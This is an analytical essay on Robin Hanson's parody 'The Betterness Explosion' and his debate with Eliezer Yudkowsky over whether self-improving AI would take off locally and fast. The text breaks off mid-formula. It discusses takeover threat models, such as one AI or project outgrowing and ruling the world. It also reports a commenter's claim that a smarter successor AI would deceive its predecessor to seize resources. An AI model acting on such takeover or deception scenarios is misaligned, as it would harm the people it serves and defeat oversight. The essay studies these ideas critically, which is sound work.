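# Robin Hanson's "The Betterness Explosion" and the argument over self-improving AI

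## What is the intelligence-explosion argument, and where did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree before 2011?

*The Betterness Explosion* is a short post that the economist Robin Hanson published in 2011 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. It parodies the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in intelligence. Hanson teaches at George Mason University. He trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher before turning to economics. His main opponent on the subject is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Both men wrote for Overcoming Bias when it was a group blog, which it remained until Yudkowsky's site LessWrong opened in 2009, according to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*.

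Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about self-improving AI for three years when Hanson wrote the parody. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and their comments on each other's posts in more than 700 pages. The parody is much easier to understand if you know some of that debate.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The website organism.earth reprints the key passage.

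With the unstated steps filled in, it goes something like this:

1. People will at some point build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than people are.
3. **Intelligence is a general ability that its owner can apply to the design of intelligence itself.** A more intelligent machine is therefore also a better designer of intelligent machines.
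4. The gains do not shrink so fast from one round of design to the next that the process stalls.
5. Therefore intelligence rises rapidly, round after round, and leaves people far behind.

The premise in bold is a stronger assumption than it seems. It is harmless for the first machine, because Good's definition already guarantees that the machine beats people at everything, including machine design. But the second machine has to be better than the first at designing machines, not just faster at arithmetic or stronger at chess, and the same goes for each machine after it. This follows if intelligence is one ability, but if it is a bundle of separate skills, someone has to show that the skill of designing minds keeps improving along with the others. Hanson aimed his parody at this premise.

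### Three claims that people run together

Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion may believe any or all of the following:

- AI will surpass people.
- Progress will then be very fast.
- One project will pull far ahead of everyone else.

In this passage, Good argues that machines would surpass people, and the word "explosion" implies that they would do so quickly. He does not argue that a single project would win. Every premise above would still hold if machine intelligence rose rapidly across thousands of firms that buy from each other, copy each other and hire away each other's staff. A separate argument is needed for a *local takeoff*, a rise so concentrated in one project that it outgrows the rest of the world.

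Yudkowsky believed all three and called the combination "foom". In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from December 2008, he described an AI that would become far smarter than anything else around, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and would then produce technology that would take people decades to develop. Ten days later he wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. In the original post he also observed that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

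In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson listed what he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed on: machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and some people should be working on how to make it friendly. But he gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 10%. That guess looks low, since Yudkowsky called a fast, local rise "likely" in his own posts.

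### The explosion Hanson does expect

Hanson accepts that growth could become much faster. He divides the past into a few growth modes, each much faster than the one before: animal brains from about 600 million years ago, humans from about 2 million, farming from about 10,000 and industry from about 200. In 2008 he estimated from this pattern that another jump was due within a century or so, that it would take a few years at most, and that the world economy would then double every week to month. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half, which seems about right for an extrapolation from four data points. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later, milder version, in which the transition takes roughly a decade and the economy then doubles every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now.

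His favourite candidate for the cause is whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a particular human brain in enough detail to run it as software. He thought this was two to six decades away and likely to arrive before anyone wrote an AI by hand. *Emulations Go Foom* describes how he thought it would happen. Nobody funds a long-shot project while it costs a trillion dollars. Once a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion, dozens of groups try, and most go out of business within a decade. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is sane and cooperative but too expensive to be much use. The group then has to cut costs, and after some easy early savings, most of the rest come from many small improvements. When an emulation costs less than the wages of the person it copies, somebody starts selling them. Cheap workers that can run faster than people and be copied in any number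 then speed up the whole economy.

Hanson's brain-emulation scenario therefore includes an explosion, but no single group would control it. He could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected rivals to catch on quickly, especially since selling the product would reveal more information. He did not expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead. The winners might get extremely rich, and a leading country might dominate the world about as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

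Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, thought this far too relaxed. He argued that a government could scan a few loyal experts, run millions of copies of them at high speed, and have a workforce with shared aims and no leaks. Hanson answered that commercial projects would choose people for their sanity and earning power rather than their loyalty, and that even twins fight. He conceded that one could imagine "an economically powerful Stalin" running such a project. Shulman's argument seems stronger, because the easy copying that makes emulations so valuable in Hanson's story would also hold a cartel together. Hanson's conclusion then depends on who builds the first emulations and why, which can't be determined from growth statistics.

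### Why Yudkowsky expected a break with the past

Yudkowsky used the idea of an optimisation process to argue that self-improving AI would not just be the next item in Hanson's series. An optimisation process is anything that can find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. (Car parts put together at random, for example, would almost certainly not make a car.) Natural selection and human thought are both optimisation processes. In the past, Yudkowsky argued, the products of optimisation kept improving while the optimiser stayed nearly fixed. Natural selection produced butterflies and cats, but its products very rarely changed how selection itself works. The invention of sex was one exception. Human culture produced writing and science, yet scientists work with the same basic brain as the first farmers.

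An AI that understood its own code would have no fixed core of this kind. Suppose someone asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming job, but the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm, so it can switch to the new one and think better when it works on the next problem. This is recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement a system makes to itself makes it better at finding the next.

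He illustrated the difference with a bond. An investor who spends the interest every year has a total return that grows in a straight line, *y = mt*. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the growth rate depends on what has already accumulated:

*dy/dt = my*, which gives *y = e^(mt)*.

Yudkowsky drew a qualitative conclusion from equations like these, that a process which feeds back into itself should either fizzle or blow up. He did not think anyone could solve them to predict a real AI. One of his examples of fizzling was an optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster), which can be run on its own code but gets only one boost, perhaps 50%. Another was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, which revised some of its own rules of thumb, got noticeably better, and then stopped improving. Smooth, manageable growth would require the returns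 to diminish at exactly the right rate, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely.

The bond is an odd choice for this purpose, because reinvested interest only compounds, as ordinary economies already do. Hanson said much the same about the mathematics in general. Usually dozens of factors speed each other up in several loops at once, and the result is still steady exponential growth with a rare jump. Picking two factors and ignoring diminishing returns will give infinity on paper, but a real foom requires a loop much stronger than everything that dampens it.

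Yudkowsky's evidence that it would be strong enough came from evolution. Under roughly constant selection, brains improved up to the human level with no sign of slowing down, and the human brain is only about three times the size expected for a primate of our build. This is some evidence, but it concerns blind search below the human level, while the question is about deliberate design above it. That gap doesn't look small, though Yudkowsky himself listed it as one of a few "small conceivable loopholes".

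### The quarrel over abstractions

Hanson grew impatient for Yudkowsky's main argument, so he wrote it out himself in *AI Go Foom* and asked whether he had it right. In his version, a machine can rewrite all of its code and redesign its hardware, while people can mostly only change themselves by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself grows faster as it gets smarter, and a faster growth rate eventually overtakes any head start. If the advantage is large enough, one computer could go within days from below human intelligence to taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied with a different formulation, about fitting curves to the history of optimisation and then feeding the output back into the input. Hanson remarked that this made everything depend on which innovations count as changes to the optimiser and which count only as its products.

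Much of the debate was then about which concepts to use when forecasting something new. Yudkowsky had contrasted his own causal reasoning with "surface" analogies. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson rejected the contrast, arguing that every abstraction leaves out some details and that the question determines which ones matter. A hammer's weight and volume matter for how hard it is to carry, while its texture and colour matter for whether it would look good on a wall, and neither set of features is deeper than the other. For AI, Hanson wanted to use economists' concepts of innovation and growth, because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing them on real cases, whereas Yudkowsky had devised his own. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson argued more generally that because new abstractions are easy to invent, they should prove useful on familiar things before anyone applies them to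 the distant future.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky replied that categories are not neutral. He thought that using the single word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came very close to assuming the conclusion. He preferred to reason from causes. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because of how its poison acts where nerves meet muscle, and the second method works even if nobody has drunk hemlock before. He had made the same point about Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed, so he saw no reason to expect the same curve if minds a million times faster replaced them.

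Each man raised a serious objection to the other's approach. Yudkowsky asked which abstractions, tested before humans existed, would have predicted humans, and Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence. Hanson had already tested Yudkowsky's theory against the historical record. He reasoned that if changes to the optimiser matter most, writing and science should coincide with the great accelerations. But the accelerations in the record are farming and industry, and Hanson did not believe that writing caused the first or scientific thinking the second. Yudkowsky replied that his theory concerned the speed of optimisation, not population or output, and had too many adjustable parts to yield such predictions.

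That reply saves the theory, but if the theory is too loose to be checked against the past, it can't justify much confidence in a prediction as specific as one AI overtaking the world in weeks. Hanson's rule also raises a problem for his own work. Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers also described a world nobody had seen, and asked why only one of them had to show that his concepts had been tested.

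By *Wrapping Up*, Hanson had traced the dispute to locality, meaning whether a single project could race ahead of the rest. That in turn depended on the relative importance of *architecture*, a mind's overall design, and *content*, the many specific skills and facts it holds. He argued that if AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers share standards and trade that content, the whole industry may advance quickly but no single project will pull ahead. A local takeoff would require one team to have a long run of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it about a million times, which Hanson thought nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture. He also expected improvements to stay where they were made, because AIs with different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned;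 in 2008, he noted, nobody writing a new AI program bought its knowledge ready-made. In Hanson's experience, AI researchers kept reusing a few architectural ideas in systems "starved for content". They still disagreed in June 2011, when, as LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* notes, they debated again in person.

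## What does the post say, and how is the parody meant to work?

Hanson published *The Betterness Explosion* on 21 June 2011, according to a list of his writing on AI in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. The post is eight paragraphs long, and he writes the first three as if he were serious.

People struggle year after year to make a few things slightly better. Hanson suggests that perhaps they just lack the right grand theory of *betterness*, his mock quantity for whatever makes things better by our standards. Suppose someone discovers the basics of this theory. He uses it to become healthier, richer, sexier and better organised, and also to improve the theory itself. After several rounds, the theory is much better and he can improve nearly everything around him. He might start a business that investors and customers flock to, win an election or raise an army. He could end up owning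 or ruling the world, so it seems very important that the first person to find the theory be nice.

Hanson then admits that this sounds silly, and points out that some "smart well-meaning folks" worry about a very similar story.

| The betterness story | The intelligence explosion, as Hanson describes it |
| --- | --- |
| Someone discovers the basics of a theory of betterness. | Someone discovers a powerful theory of intelligence. |
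| He uses it to improve himself. | He uses it to build a machine that is good at making itself more intelligent. |
| He also improves the theory, which makes the next round easier. | Each gain in intelligence makes the machine better at finding the next one. |
| After several rounds he can improve almost anything. | Within days or weeks the machine can do almost anything. |
| He may take over the world. | The machine may take over the world. |
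| He had better be a kind person. | The machine had better be friendly. |

Hanson doesn't state the last entry on the right, but regular readers of his blog would have filled it in, since "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for what he wanted to build. As in 2008, Hanson is arguing against the idea of a local takeoff rather than faster progress in general.

The first row of the table is a questionable match. Hanson's version starts with a theory of intelligence, whereas Good's argument starts with an ultraintelligent machine and would work just as well if nobody had such a theory. Hanson's version fairly describes the view of someone who hopes to write a mind from scratch after a few deep insights, but a believer in the intelligence explosion could drop the first row and keep the rest.

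### The parity argument

A parity argument holds that two cases share the same form, so whoever rejects one must reject the other or name a relevant difference. Hanson does not number his premises. Here is one way to do it, where *X* stands for either betterness or intelligence:

1. If someone found a powerful general theory of *X*, they could use it to raise *X*, use the gains to raise *X* further, and end up able to take over the world.
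2. We have good reason to expect that such a theory exists and that someone will find it.
3. Therefore we have good reason to fear a takeover of this kind.

When *X* is betterness, nearly everyone rejects the conclusion. Hanson then adds the premise that "intelligence", as the believers use the word, pretty much just means betterness, or at least mental betterness. If so, premise 2 has no more support for intelligence than for betterness, and anyone who laughs at the betterness story should not take the intelligence story especially seriously either.

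The parody doesn't reveal any mistake in the logic. Premise 1 may well be true of betterness, because a person who really had such a theory would be dangerous, but premise 2 is absurd. So if the parity argument is sound, it shows that describing a feedback loop does not make an explosion likely, and that the likelihood depends on whether there is something general to discover.

The parody cannot show that an explosion is impossible, and Hanson says as much in his last sentence, where he asks only for clearer signs that the theory exists. Later that year, lukeprog (2011) collected many kinds of objections in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* on LessWrong. A commenter there called antigonus distinguished criticisms that give reasons to think an explosion unlikely from those that only undermine the arguments for it. The second kind should move you back towards whatever probability you would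 have given an explosion without those arguments, and the parody alone is of this kind. Hanson's own probability was very low, but he got it from his views about how innovation works, and a reader who starts from a higher figure can accept the parody and still be worried.

The parody depends mostly on the premise that intelligence is nearly the same thing as betterness. Hanson makes two complaints about betterness, and only one of them clearly applies to intelligence. He says that betterness is mostly a concept about us and what we want, so there is no reason to expect powerful discoveries about it. This is true of better jokes and better hair, but less true of intelligence, because whether a machine can find the shortest route between two towns does not depend on anyone's taste. His argument needs the other complaint, which is that when we call a person, a company or a machine intelligent,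 we mean that it has many useful capabilities, and making it smarter means improving a wide range of them. This could easily be true of both betterness and intelligence.

Hanson supports this by arguing from experience that theories that help people improve things usually cover a narrow range, and that very general and useful ones are rare. This is a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the parody. But he gives no examples, and "rare" allows for a few exceptions.

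Hanson discusses one exception. If you drug a person so heavily that they can hardly think, many of their abilities improve at once when the drug wears off. He sets this case aside because the restriction was artificial, but it is hard to see why that should matter, since a natural limit can also hold back many abilities. A commenter on the post listed several such limits on the human brain: its design had to fit into DNA, it had to be compatible with the way a child develops, and it had to be useful enough to justify the large amount of resources its tissue uses. If a machine escaped limits like these, many of its abilities might improve together without anyone discovering a grand theory. Hanson would have to argue that few such limits remain once someone has built a working AI, and he doesn't do that in the post.

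### A company, an inventor and a city

Hanson had used the same device before. In a November 2008 post, the first that he and Yudkowsky reprint, he asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist reviewing an odd business plan from a company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes the improvements form a loop: tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the loop is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while. Hanson thought such "storms" usually ran out soon, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool claims to have found the next one. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince the reader that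 the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an innovation that looked much larger than farming, to leave a margin for exaggeration. He also said he would be suspicious if the company talked about discounted cash flows, since people who really believed in such a plan would not act that way.

The next day Hanson offered a real candidate. Douglas Engelbart, best known as the inventor of the computer mouse, proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools, and he then led a skilled team that did this for years. In a single demonstration in 1968, he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought that if any group had ever been in a position to try, it was this one. Engelbart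 lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He then asked what makes the scenario of a self-improving AI reasonable if the UberTool scenario is not. He made the same parity argument in 2011, with a better person in place of the company.

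Yudkowsky replied by naming a relevant difference, which is the right kind of answer to a parity argument. Engelbart's tools could not help with the most important part of the work. A word processor helps with typing, but the hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. His team also got nearly all its technology from outside. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% boost in its own productivity yields a gain of only 0.5%. Yudkowsky made up these numbers as illustrations. The result would be different, he wrote, if the UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the work that outsiders do.

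This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it also implies that a project which depends on the rest of the world for its chips, its electricity and most of its ideas will not outpace it until the project's AI can do much of the work of producing them.

In February 2010 Hanson tried the device on cities. *Is The City-ularity Near?* begins with an analysis that valued the land around New York at $5.5 trillion in 2002, for an area equal to a square 52 miles on a side. Hanson reckoned that the area held over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries, though the figures he cites give about 27%. Most of this value comes from how people have organised the city, and nobody understands at a deep level why it works so well. Hanson then imagines that some very clever people find a mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a much better one, which everybody pays trillions to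 move to. The designers spend the money on improving the theory, and eventually they build a war machine and enslave everyone else.

Hanson says nobody worries about this because nobody believes such a theory will arrive in a flash of insight. A city works well mostly because people have got a lot of details right. Each change has costs, and starting again on an empty site helps only if you are very sure which changes are good. He thinks minds, too, are huge structures whose parts depend on each other in intricate ways, so they improve best gradually.

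The city seems a better comparison than betterness. Cities have real mechanisms, and some are far more productive than others, so a theory of cities can't be dismissed as meaningless. The example also gives a reason for doubt, which is that a city's parts depend on each other, whereas the betterness story mainly invites the reader to laugh. But Hanson was more careful in the 2011 betterness post, where he asked for evidence that there is a theory that would make minds vastly more efficient all at once. In the 2010 city post he had simply denied that there is one, writing "but there isn't".

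### Replies from readers

LessWrong critics of the intelligence explosion drew on both posts, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Perspectives on intelligence explosion* lists them among the objections to the site's prevailing view. Commenters on the betterness post were divided.

One commenter called the comparison a straw man, arguing that whatever makes a better cup of tea shares no mechanism with whatever makes a better car or a better planet. In the commenter's view, a "general theory of betterness" is therefore just a string of words, and nothing about intelligence can follow from it. But the commenter found it reasonable to suppose that some mechanisms support all kinds of intelligent behaviour, and that improving them would raise intelligence in general. Hanson answered, as the commenter quotes him, that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is pretty much a comprehensive theory of betterness,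 and that theories of betterness can exist but "are unlikely to add great power", to which the commenter replied, "well, I give up."

They were closer to each other than that suggests. Hanson chose betterness because a theory of it sounds absurd, so calling it absurd is no objection. The commenter has a better objection, that intelligent behaviour might share a mechanism, whereas better tea and better cars do not. But this only shows that such a mechanism is conceivable, and Hanson never denied that. In his own reply, which is more interesting than the parody, he seems to mean that a theory broad enough to cover everything will be of little use for anything in particular. "Do more of what worked last time" applies to cooking, war and mathematics, but it won't win a war or prove a theorem. Substituting "betterness" for "intelligence" can't settle whether every general theory of thinking must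 be this weak.

Other readers thought the important difference was access to one's own source code. One wrote that if people could edit theirs and re-engineer their brains to think better, there would be a sort of betterness explosion. Someone answered that people already do this through learning and practice. The reply was that an AI would have near-perfect "neuroplasticity", meaning it could change any part of itself, while a person can change only a little. Another commenter added that an AI, unlike a human baby, would be born into a culture that already understood in detail how to make AIs.

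Being able to change something is an advantage, but you also have to know what to change. City planners can move any road they like, but Hanson's point was that they rarely know which moves will help. One sceptic also asked why the brain's fixed hardware should count as a limit when the computer's does not. A program that rewrites itself is still limited by the speed and memory of the machine it runs on.

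The most damaging objection to the parody came from a commenter who argued that AI could be improved without a general theory, though one would speed things up. Someone with a brain-like pattern running on a computer, and plenty of cheap computing power, could experiment with it. They could add some neurons and see whether it runs mazes better, copy the part that handles hearing and connect it to another stream of data, or plug in a memory module for a particular task. Evolution needed tens of thousands of years for this kind of trial and error, but software would need far less.

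This removes the first row of the table, and without it the parody is no longer funny. A person who makes himself better through thousands of small experiments is silly only in that people are slow at it and can't change very much. In the LessWrong list, lukeprog gave a similar answer to the betterness and city posts together, arguing that an intelligence explosion requires an AI that can improve itself in dozens or thousands of separate ways, relatively quickly, rather than one breakthrough that improves every capability. He added that software has advantages because it can run fast, copy itself and give all the copies the same goals.

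Hanson could accept much of this. He thought Engelbart lacked thousands of small improvements, and he expected progress in AI to consist of them. The disagreement is about who makes them. Hanson assumed a large community would, and the reply is that enough copies of one AI could be that community. That is a serious answer, though it assumes the AI is already good enough for its copies to replace the outside engineers. Another LessWrong commenter, timtyler, took a position in between. He agreed that a tiny minority breaking away from civilisation was rather unrealistic, but found it more plausible that a large coalition, or most of the planet, might win.

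### Judging a successor, and the cost of the next step

Trial and error also needs a way to tell which trials have succeeded. A commenter on Hanson's side argued that a self-improving AI would not have one. It has no example of a more intelligent mind to compare itself with, so it cannot tell whether a smarter version is sane. The commenter thought people have the same trouble with advisers and end up choosing those who tell them what they want to hear. The commenter added that the smarter version would have a motive to deceive the older one to get its resources.

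The commenter's claim goes too far when applied to ability. A weak chess player can tell that an opponent is stronger by losing to them, and the number of mazes a mind can solve is easy to count. But a maze score measures only maze-running, and if intelligence is a bundle of many skills, as Hanson believes, no single score can measure it. The worry is more convincing when applied to goals, because a successor could pass every test and still have different goals from its designer. That might make a cautious AI hesitate to improve itself, although a reckless one could go ahead.

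Another commenter thought Hanson had missed the real obstacle, which is that anything already good or complicated is hard to improve. Making the computer game StarCraft 2 run 20% better might be possible, for example, but would take a lot of work. Each round of improvement to intelligence should therefore be harder than the last.

On LessWrong, antigonus put this objection into a more exact form. Let *f(x, y)* be the difficulty, perhaps in years of work, for a designer of intelligence *x* to build a mind of intelligence *y*. People often say that smarter designers are better at designing minds. This means that if you hold *y* fixed, *f(x, y)* falls as *x* rises. But an explosion requires something else, that *f(x, x + 1)* falls, so that each designer finds it easier to build its own superior than the previous designer did. The one does not imply the other. Take

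*f(x, y) = e^(y² − x²)*.

For any fixed target *y*, a smarter designer has an easier job. Yet the difficulty of the next step up is

*f(x, x + 1) = e^(2x + 1)*,

which becomes about 7.4 times larger every time *x* rises by one. With this function, every generation is a better designer than its parents and progress still grinds to a halt.

The function is only a counterexample, not a model of real AI research. It shows that "a smarter machine is a better designer" is not enough to establish an intelligence explosion, even if intelligence is a single general ability and the parody fails. For evidence on the other side, antigonus looked to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had pointed out that a person of average intelligence can't build any sort of thinking machine, but could design a basic computer if raised to Alan Turing's level. But a basic computer is much less intelligent than Turing,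 so the example is about how easily a mind can build something less intelligent than itself. On how easily it can build something more intelligent, antigonus had not seen much evidence.

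## Is intelligence one thing that can be raised all at once?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital on 29 June 2011, eight days after Hanson published the parody. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against.

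The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. In his summary, *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and thought the result was probably weak evidence about him, since contrarians usually gain ground in such debates. It is weak evidence about the arguments too, because twenty fewer people picked a side the second time. As a commenter pointed out in the LessWrong thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, that drop is far larger than the six-vote change in the margin.

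Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have written a reply to the parody, but he answered its central comparison that evening, in an exchange that he and Hanson include in their book. Hanson repeated that intelligence is like "betterness". Yudkowsky replied that it is more like a machine with a particular design, and that one could just as well ask about the "mysterious forwardness" of a car. Hanson asked where you would look for the betterness of New York and answered that it is in thousands of little things, to which Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is like a car, not a city.

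This is a good reply to the claim that "intelligence" is too vague a word to build a theory on. "Forwardness" is a silly word too, but cars have engines, and a better engine makes a car go faster on every road. The reply is weaker against the claim that improvement comes in small pieces, because locomotives, which Hanson had just mentioned, also have engines and became faster and more efficient through many small steps.

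### Why it matters whether skills have a common cause

A made-up example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a mind's output depends equally on 100 skills, and take the output to be their geometric mean, which is the hundredth root of all the skill levels multiplied together. If someone finds a factor common to all the skills and improves it by 10%, output rises by 10%. If they improve only one skill by 10%, output is multiplied by

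*1.1^(1/100) ≈ 1.00095*,

a gain of about 0.095%. To get the full 10% from that one skill, they would have to make it nearly 14,000 times better.

We can use the same numbers to see why Hanson's view of intelligence led him to reject a local takeoff. If a hundred teams each improve a different skill by 10% and share the results, each team gains 10% overall. A team that works alone gains 0.095%. A team could also use what the others publish and keep its own work secret, which Yudkowsky told the audience, to laughter, was his institute's plan. But its lead over the others would still be only 0.095%.

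The example makes the big assumption that no skill helps with any other. If one of the hundred is skill at learning, improving it will eventually raise the rest. Yudkowsky made this point in the debate. He said Hanson had to show both that a mind needs a lot of content and that there is no "master trick" for acquiring it.

Yudkowsky suggested two such tricks. One was Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of every hypothesis as evidence comes in, though he admitted that real minds can only approximate the full calculation. The other was science, since chemists and biologists use the same experimental method. Hanson answered that science needed enough people communicating with each other, and that nobody's brain had to change for it. He may be right, but the method is still just as general. His answer does suggest that a master trick can belong to a whole community, in which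 case no single team could keep it to itself.

### Hanson's case for content

Hanson accepted that minds far more powerful than ours are possible. When someone in the audience asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, could take over the world, he had no doubt that it could. He thought one the size of a mobile phone probably could too. But he questioned how a machine that starts out knowing almost nothing would become that powerful.

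Hanson said that about 70% of world income goes to pay for creatures that think. But it is an open question how much of their value comes from general thinking ability and how much from knowing many particular things. Hanson argued that Jane Street's employees were useful because they had learned their jobs from other people and from practice. Yudkowsky replied that the firm had first needed very smart people whom it could teach, and guessed that it would fall in the rankings if it hired people with IQs 30 points lower. Both are surely right about Jane Street, so the example does little to show how much general ability matters compared with particular knowledge.

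In his summary, Hanson gave several reasons to think that powerful new insights into the architecture of minds are rare:

- Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that broad innovations usually need many small ones to support them. Hanson linked this point to *The Betterness Explosion*, where he had already argued that very general improvements are rare.
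- Most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and the recent ones came from combining many small contributions.
- Douglas Lenat concluded from Eurisko, the self-modifying program that Yudkowsky admired, that what it lacked was knowledge. The more a system knows, the faster it can learn.

Lenat's later project, Cyc, complicates the last reason. Cyc is a huge store of hand-entered knowledge, and Yudkowsky pointed out that by Lenat's theory it should have taken off. Hanson conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might need more content or a different kind. Eurisko stalled despite its promising architecture, and Cyc did not take off despite having plenty of content. This is some evidence that a mind needs both, but not much evidence about which is scarcer.

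The first reason is the most general, but it is about how often broad innovations happen. Even if they are rare, there could be one very important exception, and Yudkowsky thought the human brain was such an exception.

### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a modest change can raise many abilities together came from chimpanzees. Their ancestors and ours separated about five million years ago, which he considered too short for evolution to build complicated new machinery in the brain. Chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as ours, though some of ours are larger. Yet chimpanzees do not outperform people in any branch of science by having more relevant content. He also mentioned Kanzi, an ape who learned a remarkable amount by watching researchers teach his mother but did not go on to do science.

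Hanson first answered that chimpanzees fail in human society because they aren't domesticated, and that most animals refuse to take orders even when they are smart enough to understand them. Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson replied that many roles in a laboratory don't require much intelligence, which got a laugh but avoided the question.

His second answer is much better. He argues that humans won because they could accumulate insights through culture, helped by language, free hands and wide ranges. Culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough to support it, and then knowledge builds up from one generation to the next. A small difference between two species could therefore have enormous consequences without any great difference in brain design. Hanson granted that something had happened to humans, but asked, "how many more things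 are there like that?"

Culture may well explain the human lead, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the parody, because the ability to learn from other people isn't a narrow skill. Over time it improved medicine, weapons, music and mathematics, so at least one change has raised a very wide range of abilities. The improvement was also slow by human standards. Hanson noted that the first humans could not immediately support a larger population, and that only the growth rate went up.

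Yudkowsky's *New report*, which outlines a later report of his, leaves open why humans outperform chimpanzees. Each person might be smarter, or the ability to accumulate knowledge might have brought a one-time gain. If the one-time gain explains most of the difference, the comparison gives little reason to expect another jump of the same size when machines become smarter than people.

Yudkowsky also argued that the brain's design must be fairly compact, because the human genome has only about 30,000 genes for the whole body. He guessed that building an intelligent machine would take about ten more major insights, "probably not a hundred", and admitted that this was mostly intuition. A commenter on LessWrong's *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* objected that the amount of information is a poor guide to difficulty, because one megabyte containing a thousand deep insights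 would be harder to understand than a vastly larger file with ten insights and a long list of parts.

### IQ and speed

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number, the *g* factor, which accounts for as much of the correlation between tests as one number can. Yudkowsky himself called it "pretty weak evidence" that intelligence is one thing, though it looks like direct evidence.

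Hanson agreed that the correlation between mental abilities exists but denied that it reveals something an engineer could build into a machine. It may arise because people who are smart in one way tend to have children with people who are smart in another, because skill at one task makes other tasks easier, or because brains differ in some overall chemical resource. He saw little reason to believe that people with high IQs have a feature of brain architecture that others lack.

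Only the first of these explanations fully fits the parody. If skill at one task helps with others, improvements will spread. And if brains share a chemical resource, more of it would improve many abilities together, as a common factor would. Still, *g* describes differences among people whose brains are built in nearly the same way, so we can't infer from it how far anyone could raise such a factor, or whether a machine would have one.

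Speed is a better candidate for something that can be raised all at once. Yudkowsky said that a laptop ran at about two billion cycles a second, compared with about 200 for the brain. If a machine could do the brain's kind of thinking a million times faster, it would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. The time since Socrates would take it about 21 hours. (Yudkowsky said eight, which seems to have been a slip.) This would require no theory of intelligence, only a working mind and faster hardware, and nearly all of the machine's mental work would speed up together.

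Hanson replied that fast chips and editable code don't count as architectural insights, because every competing team would have them. He said the same about emulated brains that run twenty times faster than biological ones, unless one team's emulations were cheaper to run than everyone else's. This is a fair objection to a local takeoff, but it doesn't support the parody's more general claim that improving many different capacities at once is very hard.

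Hanson did describe one case in which a single team might get far ahead. A brain emulation doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person and its owner can copy it. If computing is already cheap when a team gets the model of the brain cells right, that team could suddenly have a great many workers. He thought this relatively unlikely. A commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that other kinds of AI could have a similar threshold. Even if everyone can build a machine as smart as a chimpanzee, one group might take the last step to human level in secret, and that step might be fairly small. This argument again depends on the chimpanzee comparison, and on whether the step is small for engineers as well as for evolution.

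### Does a definition help?

Hanson said more than once in the debate that he wasn't sure the idea of being smart in general made sense. Another commenter in the thread replied that he would not say this if he knew the work of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers who had published a formal definition in 2007. They define the intelligence of an agent as

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)*,

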